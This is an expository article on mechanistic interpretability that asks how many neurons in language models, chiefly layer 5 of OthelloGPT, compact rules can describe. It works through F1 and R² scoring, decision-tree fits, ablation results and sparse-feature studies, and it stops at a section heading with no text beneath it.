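# How many neurons in a large model can be described by compact rules, and what the rest may compute

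## Neurons, rules and the choices behind any percentage

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It contains many thousands of small units called neurons, each of which produces a single number for every piece of text. Some neurons produce a high number under a condition that a person can write in one line, such as "the text is in French". Researchers have tried and failed to find short descriptions for many others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal mechanisms of trained networks, don't yet know what share of neurons have short descriptions or what the rest compute.

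Doubts about reading a network neuron by neuron are older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a 1986 discussion by Geoffrey Hinton and others of how a network can spread one concept over several units. Researchers still inspected single neurons by hand, and in the 2010s they found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Many later stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes splitting a network into its neurons as the naive approach. Interest in neurons has since returned. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports compact rules for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer of a model that plays the board game Othello. How much such a figure means depends on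 the method used to obtain it.

### From text to a neuron's activation

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, punctuation marks or fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". A transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers affect one another through it.

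Attention layers move information between tokens, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal meaning if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token's vector separately. They contain the neurons, and each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

A neuron in a plain MLP layer has a list of input weights w, a constant b and a list of output weights v. If x is the residual-stream vector after a rescaling step, the neuron's activation is

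a = f(w · x + b)

Here w · x is the dot product, which is large when x has a large component in the direction of w, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. The simplest is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer then adds each neuron's a × v to the stream.

Many current models use a gated version instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several and got better predictions from them, for which he offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". One variant, SwiGLU, went into the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Its neurons have two lists of input weights, g for the gate and u for the linear part:

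a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish is roughly a smoothed ReLU. The second factor can have either sign, so the same neuron adds v to the stream on some tokens and subtracts it on others, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. A description of a gated neuron may therefore need two parts, one for each sign.

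The reason to look at single neurons is that f acts on each number separately. Take two neurons whose inputs are (1, −1). ReLU turns the pair into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Rotating the axes therefore changes what the layer computes. The residual stream has no such function, so we could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and have the same model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out a privileged basis, and generally reserves the word "neuron" for them.

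A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron means anything, but doesn't guarantee that it does. The residual stream's axes also turn out to be somewhat special in practice, though in theory they shouldn't be. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm. The choice of axes still matters a good deal. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when choosing among neuron activations than among the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs.

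### What a neuron can stand for

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". The model often represents it as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons whose strength tracks the property. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three in the toy-model paper without committing to any, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that the word now mostly refers to one entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a tool described below.

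A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent property. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found one in Pythia, a family of open language models, that is active almost only on French text. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties. For example, one neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

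In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. In the simplest toy case, a network learns to store five features in two dimensions. When features far outnumber neurons, each neuron must on average respond to more than one feature, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two features lie along the two diagonals of a pair of neurons, both neurons are polysemantic, even though there are only two features and their directions don't overlap.

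Distributed computation is computation whose result appears only in the joint activity of many neurons. In a small example from Gurnee and colleagues, three neurons in one layer all fire on "social security" and on many other phrases. None of them identifies "social security" alone, but their sum separates it almost perfectly from everything else.

### Learned features and ablation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to separate overlapping features. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature activations, its dictionary, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and keeps the list sparse, so only a few features are active on any one token. Researchers hope that each feature will be easier to describe than a neuron. However, the rebuild is never exact. Arora and colleagues also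 point out that part of the model's computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret, and that learned features can split one property among themselves or absorb cases that belong to other features.

A transcoder is trained to predict a whole MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it is given. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) describes a transcoder as a wider MLP in which few units are active at a time. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. Training them minimises the squared error of the predicted output together with the size of the feature activations, and does not change the language model.

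Ablation is the standard test of whether a unit matters. The experimenter sets the unit's activation to zero, or to its average over some dataset, and measures how much worse the model performs. Zero is simpler, but if the activation is rarely zero in normal use, the later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training, which may cause some of the damage. Using the average avoids part of this problem.

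### Rules, trees and two scores

A compact description states when a unit is active, or how strongly, and is much shorter than a table of its activations. The strictest kind is a rule, a condition built from yes/no facts about the input with AND, OR and NOT. Any rule can be written as an OR of ANDs, which is a list of clauses that each require certain facts to be true or false. The rule holds when at least one clause does. A decision tree is a chain of yes/no tests that ends in a prediction, and its depth is the largest number of tests on one path. Each path to a high prediction is an AND of its test results, so the high paths together make an OR of ANDs. Singh and colleagues turned their trees into rules this way and simplified some of the conditions. For example, "not theirs and not empty", for a square on the board, became "mine".

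This worked example uses an invented neuron and the rule "the token is 'return' AND the text is a program in the language Go". The table gives the neuron's activation on eight inputs.

| Input | Rule holds | Activation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "return", first Go program | yes | 8 | 5 |
| "return", second Go program | yes | 6 | 5 |
| "return", third Go program | yes | 4 | 5 |
| "return", fourth Go program | yes | 2 | 5 |
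| "return", Python program | no | 4 | 1 |
| "return", novel | no | 0 | 1 |
| "func", Go program | no | 0 | 1 |
| "the", news story | no | 0 | 1 |

F1 grades a description as a guess at whether the neuron is on or off. With the threshold that Singh and colleagues use, a tenth of the maximum activation, this neuron is on for five inputs. The rule holds for four inputs, and the neuron is on for all four, so precision (the share of the rule's hits that are right) is 4/4 = 1. Recall, the share of "on" inputs that the rule catches, is 4/5 = 0.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

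F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.89

R² measures how well a description predicts the strength of a neuron's activation, as the share of the variance in the activation that it predicts. If the rule predicts one number where it holds and another where it fails, the best choices are the two group averages, 5 and 1. The squared errors then add up to 20 in the Go group and 12 in the other, or 32 in total. The squared distances of the activations from their overall average, 3, add up to 64, so R² is 1 − 32/64 = 0.5.

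R² = 1 − 32/64 = 0.5

With a pass mark of 0.7, this neuron has a compact description by F1 but not by R². Adding a second clause, "OR (the token is 'return' AND the text is a Python program)", raises F1 to 1. A depth-three tree can make a separate prediction for the Python case, but R² still reaches only 1 − 20/64 = 0.69, because neither version accounts for the spread from 2 to 8 among the Go programs.

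### Seven choices behind a percentage

Any reported share of describable neurons depends on the unit counted. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron as two units, which doubles the number to describe and makes each one simpler. The share depends just as much on the vocabulary, the set of facts that a description may mention. If the vocabulary lacks "the text is Python", a description cannot include the toy neuron's second clause. Othello has a short, complete list of 320 yes/no facts, which cover who holds each square, which square the last move took and which discs it flipped, but nobody has such a list for English.

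The percentage also depends on the size limit for rules. Singh and colleagues point out that a tree of depth four may miss a neuron that needs five facts at once. But with no limit, eight long clauses would "describe" any neuron on eight inputs by copying out the table. The choice of score matters too, as the gap between 0.89 and 0.5 shows. F1 leaves out inputs on which rule and neuron are both off, so adding a million such news stories would not change it. The pass mark is close to arbitrary, and Singh and colleagues give counts at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

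The choice of which inputs to sample may be the easiest to overlook. Without the Python program in the table, the original rule would score a perfect F1. The sample also changes how real neurons look. In 300 million tokens, the neuron that fires on "prime factors" fires on an assortment of phrases. In 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples are the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, though in raw counts paper titles made up less than half of its activations. Most of the others were section titles, so the label's main fault was being too narrow. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as coherent as transcoder features when only the strongest activations are considered, but noticeably less coherent across the full range.

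The last choice is how to weight the neurons. A plain count treats them all equally, but weighting them by how often they fire, or by their effect on the output, can change the percentage greatly. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted the transcoder features that closely match a single neuron. In the late layers of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, these features make up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. Weighting by effect can be even more uneven. Arora and colleagues reproduced Llama's subject–verb agreement almost fully with about 200 neurons, so the percentage for that task would depend almost entirely on how many of those neurons can be described.

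The neurons that fail a stated test of compact description are the remainder. Its size moves with every one of these choices.

### A short description and a separate job

A high F1 or R² shows only that a neuron's activation has a short description. It doesn't measure whether the neuron has a function of its own, such that the model's output gets worse without it.

The French neurons show how much the answers can differ. Gurnee and colleagues set one French neuron to zero in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons. The model's prediction error rose by 8% on French text and hardly at all on other text. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, doing the same raised the error on French text by 0.2%. "Active on French" describes both neurons well, but very little in the larger model depends on its neuron. Other neurons may supply the same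 information, or this one may never have contributed much. Ablating neurons one at a time cannot distinguish these possibilities, because neurons that back each other up will each look useless when removed alone.

A rule for when a neuron fires also leaves out v, the vector that the neuron adds to the stream. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well "the disc on G2 has just been flipped" predicts their firing and examined the top four. Two of them add to the stream the information that G2 now belongs to the opponent, and the other two do different things related to G2. Someone who looked only at the rule would take all four for duplicates, because each appears to detect the same event.

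Neurons that lack compact descriptions can also form a clear signal together. Each of the three "social security" neurons fires on many unrelated phrases and would fail most tests of compact description, but their sum is a clean signal that a later layer could use. Showing that a later layer does use it requires intervening on all three neurons together.

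## Decision trees fitted to neurons in an Othello-playing model

Researchers can describe the state of an Othello game with a short list of facts, so they can check a neuron against every one before they give up on describing it. The rules of the game also suggest what the neurons might detect, because a model can't reliably predict legal moves unless it somehow picks out the patterns that make them legal.

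### OthelloGPT and its board

Two players, black and white, take turns on a board of 64 squares that starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn, and a game lasts at most 60 moves.

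OthelloGPT is a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict the next move in Othello from the list of moves so far. It never receives the rules or a picture of the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a model with 25.3 million parameters, eight layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each MLP layer has 2,048 neurons, for a total of 16,384. Researchers number the layers from 0, so layer 5 is the sixth.

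*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the released model's top prediction was a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions (99.94%) from 1,000 random games. The rate was 98.67% just after a player had missed a turn, which the list of moves doesn't mark. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. These results are compatible because a model can rank a legal move first and still give a few per cent of the probability to illegal ones.

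Researchers test whether the model keeps track of the board with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. Li and colleagues' linear probes were right only 76% to 79% of the time about whether a square was black, white or empty. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes can recover the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this works only when each square is coded as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move. Editing the model's internal board by shifting activations along the probes' directions also changes its predictions to moves that are legal on the edited board.

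Singh and colleagues, who fitted the decision trees, trained such a probe on the stream after layer 5, and it was 99.4% accurate. After they deleted the directions it used, a newly trained probe was 33% accurate, the same as guessing among three options. So the stream there doesn't seem to hold a second linear copy of the board.

The coding also affects the length of a rule. If squares are coded as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", the shortest diagonal line that makes D1 a legal move takes three facts to describe: D1 is empty, E2 is theirs and F3 is mine. If squares are coded by colour, the same condition needs one clause for black's turn and another for white's, each with a fourth fact specifying whose turn it is. A researcher who had only the colours would find longer rules for the same neurons and might conclude that the neurons were more complicated.

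### The "bag of heuristics" report of 2024

In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager proposed that OthelloGPT had learned a "bag of heuristics" for computing the state of the board and the legal moves. These are many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board and are often but not always right. They couldn't rule out that the model had also learned a single compact algorithm.

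One of their examples is a neuron in layer 1, number 421. Its rule is roughly this:

IF A4 was just played AND B4 is occupied AND C4 is occupied, THEN move B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The four squares lie in a line from the edge of the board to D4, a centre square that always holds a disc. If the opponent has just played A4 and the next two squares are occupied, the opponent has probably captured something along the line. But the rule is only a good guess, since A4 may have been legal because of a line in another direction. The neuron also fires when B4 or C4 was already "mine" and the opponent captured nothing along the line. In those cases, the model computes the right board only in later layers. The rule applies only to this part of the board, so the same pattern one column along needs another neuron.

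A person would track the board by updating it after each move, in up to 60 steps. A transformer with eight layers can't do this, because each layer adds only one step of computation. It could plausibly get around this limit by making many local guesses in parallel and correcting them later.

Lin and colleagues also studied how the model computes legal moves from the board. A line that makes a move legal consists of an empty square, one or more of the opponent's discs, and a disc of one's own at the far end. They counted 1,036 possible lines and found 610 neurons that each predict, with an F1 above 0.99, whether any of a group of lines leading to the same move is present. Such neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 covered 75.2% of the lines. Coverage rose to 90.6% when they included all neurons and lowered the F1 threshold to 0.9.

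Those percentages are shares of lines and don't measure what share of the neurons has a rule. A model could cover every line with a few hundred neurons and use thousands of others in ways that nobody can describe.

Lin and colleagues removed line-detecting neurons one at a time and measured the change in the probability of the move that each neuron's lines make legal. In layers 3 to 6, removing a neuron lowered the probability of that move by 1.5% on average and changed that of other moves by 0.03%. Neurons in layer 7, the last layer, detect the same lines but lower the move's probability, and removing one raised it by 15% on average. Lin and colleagues suggested that this is because the moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones, so a good model must give each legal move the same probability and lower any that is too high.

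### How Singh and colleagues fitted the trees

Singh and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2024 report, started from the neurons instead of the lines. For each neuron, they looked for the short rule that best fit its activation.

They described each position with 320 yes/no facts, five for each of the 64 squares: mine, theirs, empty, just flipped and just played. They then ran OthelloGPT on 6,000 games, which contain at most about 350,000 positions that the model can process, and recorded every neuron's activation in each position.

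Singh and colleagues then fitted a regression tree to predict each neuron's activation from the 320 facts. The usual training procedure tries each fact, splits the positions by whether the fact is true, and predicts the average activation in each group. It keeps the fact that reduces the squared error most and repeats the search inside each group. They limited each tree to a depth of four, which allows at most 16 endpoints, and scored it by its R².

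They chose 6,000 games after a trial with samples of 60 to 30,000 games. The trial used a different kind of tree, up to eight questions deep, that only predicts whether a neuron is on or off. They counted the neurons for which such a tree had an F1 above 0.7 on 500 further games, and the count nearly stopped rising at 6,000 games. A depth-eight tree can have 256 endpoints and needs more data than a depth-four tree, which can have 16, so lack of data probably does not limit the depth-four trees.

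The last step combines the paths in each tree that lead to high predictions into a rule, an OR of ANDs. The method works for any unit with an activation, and *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* applies a version of it to learned features in a smaller Othello model.

### A diagonal move worked through

Some of the neurons that Singh and colleagues describe detect when a diagonal move becomes legal. Take an invented neuron of this type. Its activation is 3 when a move to D1 is legal along the diagonal D1, E2, F3, G4, H5, and 0 otherwise. There are three ways for the move to be legal, with one, two or three of the opponent's discs in the line:

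- D1 is empty, E2 is theirs, F3 is mine.
- D1 is empty, E2 and F3 are theirs, G4 is mine.
- D1 is empty, E2, F3 and G4 are theirs, H5 is mine.

A tree of depth four can first test whether D1 is empty. If it is, the tree tests whether E2 is theirs, and if so, whether F3 is theirs. If F3 is theirs, the tree then tests whether G4 is mine. Otherwise, it tests whether F3 is mine. This tree has six endpoints.

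| Answers on the path | What they mean for the line | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| D1 is not empty | Nobody can move to D1 | 0 |
| D1 is empty, E2 is not theirs | No line starts here | 0 |
| D1 is empty, E2 is theirs, F3 is not theirs, F3 is mine | One disc is trapped | 3 |
| D1 is empty, E2 is theirs, F3 is not theirs, F3 is not mine | F3 is empty and breaks the line | 0 |
| D1 is empty, E2 is theirs, F3 is theirs, G4 is mine | Two discs are trapped | 3 |
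| D1 is empty, E2 is theirs, F3 is theirs, G4 is not mine | Three discs may be trapped, depending on H5 | 0.15 |

The last prediction is the average, 3/20, if we assume that the three-disc line is present in one in twenty of the positions that end there. The tree can't include a question about H5 because its four questions are already used.

Two paths have a high prediction. On the first, "F3 is not theirs and F3 is mine" shortens to "F3 is mine", and the rule becomes:

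(D1 is empty AND E2 is theirs AND F3 is mine) OR (D1 is empty AND E2 is theirs AND F3 is theirs AND G4 is mine)

The tree's rule is correct whenever it applies, and it misses only the line with three discs. If that line is rare, the tree will still have a high R². A tree would fit a neuron that responded only to the three-disc line much less well, because that condition has five parts.

Lin and colleagues' 1,036 lines include 440 (42%) with three or more opposing discs, and an exact rule for any of those needs at least five facts. The longest lines, which run the full width of the board, need eight. Long lines turn up less often in play than short ones, which reduces their effect on the scores.

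### The result for layer 5

The 913 neurons whose trees reached an R² above 0.7 make up 44.6% of layer 5, which leaves 1,135 neurons in the remainder.

Layer 5 is a favourable place to look for neurons that compact rules can describe. Lin and colleagues found that the model has mostly worked out the board by around that layer and decides on legal moves in the last two, with no sharp boundary between the two jobs. They found few line-detecting neurons in layers 0 to 2. Cao and colleagues, summarising the tree results, place the neurons that implement the trapping condition mainly in layers 5 and 6. Othello's rules depend on the current board, so they match neurons most directly where the model has worked out the board and is starting to use it. The 44.6% therefore describes one well-chosen layer, not the share of the model's 16,384 neurons that rules can describe.

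Singh and colleagues compared the trees with two other ways to fit a short description. The lasso predicts the activation as a weighted sum of facts, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, and suits a neuron that adds up evidence. RIPPER learns an ordered list of AND clauses for when a neuron is on, so it suits a neuron that responds to a few exact patterns.

RIPPER's clauses can also show which facts matter most to a neuron. Singh and colleagues gave each fact f the weight

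w(f) = sum over the clauses r that contain f of F1 × (1 / length of r) × (1 / rank of r)^0.7

where F1 is the score of the neuron's whole list. A fact in a short clause near the top of an accurate list gets a high weight. For example, with an F1 of 0.9, a fact in a three-part clause earns 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 if the clause is first and about 0.18 if it is second. They kept the facts whose weight was at least two standard deviations above the average.

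Singh and colleagues also listed facts for each neuron without looking at its activations. The probes give a direction in the residual stream for each of the 320 facts, and a neuron's input weights are a direction in the same space. A fact should raise the neuron's activation if the two directions line up closely, and lower it if they point in opposite directions. They again kept the facts whose alignment was more than two standard deviations from the average. A rule is better supported if its facts also appear on this list, because a tree fitted to activations alone may use a fact that merely tends to accompany the real cause. This is a real risk in Othello, since neighbouring squares fill at similar times and one move can flip several of them together.

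### Replacing and removing neurons

A good fit doesn't show that a neuron affects the model's output, so Singh and colleagues also tried replacing neurons' activations with the decision trees' predictions and, separately, setting the activations to zero.

Replacing a neuron's activation with the tree's prediction tests whether the part of the activation that the tree misses affects the model's output. For a tree that passes, that part can be up to 30% of the variance. A harmless replacement would be weak evidence on its own, because replacing a neuron that has no effect on the output also does no harm. It becomes informative when removing the same neuron harms the model's performance.

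The most specific removal test covers the 60 squares that start empty. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal pointing towards the middle of the board and one along a row or column. Both patterns were equally far from the four centre squares, so neither had the advantage of being where discs appear earlier. The researchers randomly chose one pattern as the target and used the other as the control. They then set to zero the neurons whose rules match the target pattern and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the move in positions where the target pattern made it legal, and in positions where the control pattern did.

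The size of the contrast depends on the measure. The probability of the legal move fell about twice as much on target patterns as on controls. Singh and colleagues also counted how often the probability fell below 1%, which happened about four or ten times as often on target patterns, depending on which squares they included. The "5-10 fold" in the paper's abstract therefore fits the count of very low probabilities much better than the average drop.

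A count of this kind can exaggerate a difference. If a move starts with a probability of 10%, a drop of 5 points leaves it at 5%, and a drop of 9.5 points leaves it at 0.5%. The second drop is less than twice as large, but only the second counts as a failure. The twofold figure is the safer summary of how selective the removed neurons are. It also shows that removing them appreciably damages the control patterns, which would not happen if the neurons were devoted to the target pattern alone.

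Removing the neurons hardly affects the model's overall accuracy on legal moves. One reason is that other neurons, or attention heads, can supply enough of the same information to keep the legal move's score above those of the illegal ones. Another is that the accuracy measure depends only on how the scores rank, so a large change in a score can leave accuracy unchanged. If a position has eight legal moves, Singh and colleagues count one of them as correctly predicted when its score is among the model's top eight. In one of their examples, removing the neurons cut the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) for D1 from 8.56 to 4.05. The illegal moves had logits of about 2.19, so the prediction still counted as accurate.

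But a fall of 4.51 in a logit is large. It divides the odds of D1 against any move with an unchanged logit by e^4.51, or about 91. If seven other legal moves had stayed at 8.56, the probability of D1 would have dropped from about 12.5% to about 0.16%. So the same removal can be a failure by the 1% measure and a success by the accuracy measure. In another example, the logit fell to 1.61, which put D1 below some illegal moves and outside the top eight, so it did count as an error.

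The removals suggest that neurons with a matching rule contribute more to the moves that the rule describes than to comparable moves. They also suggest that other mechanisms keep most legal moves ranked above most illegal ones after those neurons are gone. The experiments don't show how much of this ranking comes from the remaining rule-based neurons, the neurons that rules don't describe, or the attention heads.

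### How strict is a tree of depth four?

Singh and colleagues suggest that the neurons without a good tree "likely participate in more distributed or non-rule-based computations". They acknowledge that the trees' depth is limited and that trees may fail to describe neurons that depend on continuous quantities. A short calculation shows how much the depth limit alone could matter.

Imagine a neuron that takes in k yes/no facts, each worth 1 if true and 0 if false, and adds them up. The facts are independent of each other and each is true half the time. Before ReLU, the neuron's formula is

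a = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k

and ReLU leaves it unchanged, since it can't be negative. Each fact has a variance of 1/4, and the variances of independent facts add up, so the variance of the activation is k/4.

A tree of depth d learns the value of at most d of the facts on any path. The other k − d remain unknown, and the best it can do is predict their average. The variance that remains at every endpoint is then (k − d)/4, which gives

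R² = 1 − [(k − d)/4] / [k/4] = d/k

A tree of depth four scores 4/5 = 0.80 on a neuron that adds five facts, which passes the 0.7 threshold, but only 4/6 = 0.67 on a neuron that adds six. The second neuron fails even though one line of arithmetic describes it exactly. A tree would need a depth of 14 and 16,384 endpoints to reach 0.7 on a sum of 20 facts. The lasso, which fits a weighted sum, can describe the same neuron almost perfectly with 20 weights.

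Equal weights are the hardest case for a tree. When the weights are unequal, the best tree tests the four facts with the largest weights, and R² is the sum of those four weights' squares divided by the sum of all the weights' squares. If one of the six facts has weight 3 and the others have weight 1, the tree scores (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/(9 + 5) = 0.86 and passes.

A small change to the neuron turns the sum into a strict rule. If we subtract k − 1 from the sum before ReLU, the neuron outputs 1 when all k facts are true and 0 in every other case, so it computes an AND. One might expect a tree to handle this better than a sum, but it does worse. Take k = 5. The neuron is on in 1/32 of positions, so its variance is 1/32 × 31/32 = 31/1,024. After four "yes" answers the tree has narrowed things down to 1/16 of positions, and the neuron is on in half of these. The tree predicts 0.5 there and makes a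 squared error of 1/4 each time, or 16/1,024 averaged over all positions. R² is therefore 1 − 16/31 = 0.48. In general, for an AND of k facts with k at least as large as d,

R² = (2^d − 1) / (2^k − 1)

| Facts the neuron uses | R² at depth four if it adds them | R² at depth four if it requires them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

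So a neuron can exactly follow a rule with a single clause of five facts and still fail by a wide margin. A tree of depth eight could describe every neuron in the table exactly, but for the sum of eight facts it would need all 256 endpoints, which is too many to be much of a summary.

Real facts about an Othello board are neither independent nor true half the time, so actual neurons can score very differently. Lin and colleagues found what they call clock neurons, whose activation depends more on how far the game has gone than on which moves the players made. The move number isn't among the 320 facts, but every move adds one disc, so it equals the number of occupied squares minus four. A neuron whose activation rises in proportion to the move number is adding up 60 facts of the form "this square is not empty".

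The 60 facts all become true as the game goes on, so each one helps predict the others. If they were independent, four questions would give an R² of only 4/60, or 0.07. If instead the squares filled in a completely random order and every stage of the game were equally common in the data, four questions would give an R² of about 0.69, just under the pass mark. A real tree might do better by splitting on four squares that distinguish different stages, because some squares tend to fill early and others late. Whether such a neuron passes may well depend on details unrelated to how simple it is.

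### What a failed fit shows

A neuron fails when the training procedure finds no tree that predicts 70% of the variance in its activation by checking at most four of these 320 facts per position. The neuron may still add up six facts, respond to one long line, or depend on something that isn't on the list. Cao and colleagues found that the residual stream after layer 5 separates legal from illegal moves along a linear direction, so the neurons in layers 6 and 7 can use facts about legality directly. A tree fitted to one of those neurons has to reconstruct each such fact from single squares, which may take more than four checks.

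The search can also fail. If a neuron fires when exactly one of two facts is true, asking about either fact alone may not reduce the error, so a procedure that adds one question at a time can miss both.

A fit would also fail if the neuron had no meaning apart from others in its layer, which remains a serious possibility. The tree fits can't distinguish a neuron like this from one that adds up six squares, because both get a low score. In *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, Maar (2025) took his tests of how the model flips discs as mild evidence against rules in single neurons, though he had tried only a narrow set of rules.

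Deeper trees would capture neurons that respond to long lines, weighted sums those that compute counts, and a longer list of facts those that respond to whether a move is legal. Adding these descriptions to the trees that already pass can only shrink the remainder in layer 5. So at most 1,135 neurons there lack a short description at this pass mark, and the true number may be much smaller.

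## What remains unexplained in the Othello model

A neuron can fail a rule test for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different experiment.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron mixes features | Split the layer into sparse features and fit the same trees to them | The features have short rules where the neurons had none |
| The vocabulary lacks a fact | Add the fact and refit a small tree | The score rises without a bigger tree |
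| The tree is too small | Fit a bigger tree, or many trees, to the same facts | The score rises without new facts |
| The computation isn't rule-like | Fit a weighted sum, or describe several neurons together | The sum or the group has a short description and the single neuron has no short rule |

The rest of the set-up has to stay fixed, because if researchers change the vocabulary and the tree size together, they can't tell which change raised the score. The causes also overlap. A neuron that fires on "A and B" or on an unrelated "C and D" mixes two features, yet a tree of depth four describes it exactly. A third pair raises the required depth to six, so the mixing looks like a problem of tree size.

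### Sparse features on a smaller board

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a master's thesis Zhiyuan Zhang submitted at UCLA in March 2026, tries to distinguish some of these causes. Zhang trained a transformer on about 5.7 million random games on a 6×6 board. The model has six layers, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and 512 neurons in each MLP layer. In a position with k legal moves, an average of 99.62% of its top k predictions are legal.

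Zhang fitted trees to learned features rather than to the 512 neurons. Each layer has a transcoder in place of its MLP and a separate SAE on the residual stream after the layer. Each dictionary can hold 8,192 features, but most never fire. The transcoder in layer 0 uses 543 features, with about 14 active on a typical token. The transcoder in layer 5, the last layer, uses 3,151, with about 228 active.

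The training rewarded correct predictions of the next move and a small number of active features, but had no separate term for matching the MLP's output. A transcoder trained this way can pass a different signal to later layers as long as the predictions come out right, so some of its features may not exist in the original model. The model's accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6% with any one of these transcoders in place, but that is not enough to support Zhang's inference that features without good rules reflect the model's own representations and not poor training.

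The vocabulary has about 700 yes/no facts, compared with 320 in the study by Singh and colleagues. The additions include the last six moves, the directions in which discs flipped, the number of discs on the board and the number of legal moves. Trees could be up to ten tests deep, which allows up to 1,024 endpoints. Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best one if none reached that score.

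| Layer | Transcoder features, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder features, F1 above 0.90 | SAE features, F1 above 0.99 | SAE features, F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

In layer 5, 53 of the 2,938 transcoder features that Zhang analysed pass the 0.99 threshold and 2,079 pass 0.90, so rules describe almost none of the layer or most of it, depending on the threshold. The trend across layers also depends on the threshold. At 0.99, the share of transcoder features with good rules falls from each layer to the next, which Zhang presents as a shift from simple facts to complex representations. At 0.90, the share falls until layer 3 and then climbs back most of the way.

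Neither mark measures how short a description is. The rule for one transcoder feature in layer 4 is a single test, "the opponent holds square 8", yet the feature fails the strict mark with an F1 of 0.959. Conversely, Zhang regards most of the layer-5 features above 0.90 as moderate fits by deep trees that people can't really understand.

The sampling probably inflates the scores too. Zhang drew equal numbers of positions with the feature on and off before fitting each tree. In a balanced sample, a rule that fires on 90% of the "on" positions and 10% of the "off" positions has an F1 of 0.90. But the average working feature in layer 5 is on for only about 7.2% of tokens (228 out of 3,151). At that rate, the same rule's precision drops to 0.41 and its F1 to 0.57. If Zhang's test positions had the same balance as the training positions, many features that pass 0.90 would score far lower in ordinary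 games.

### A hundred trees instead of one

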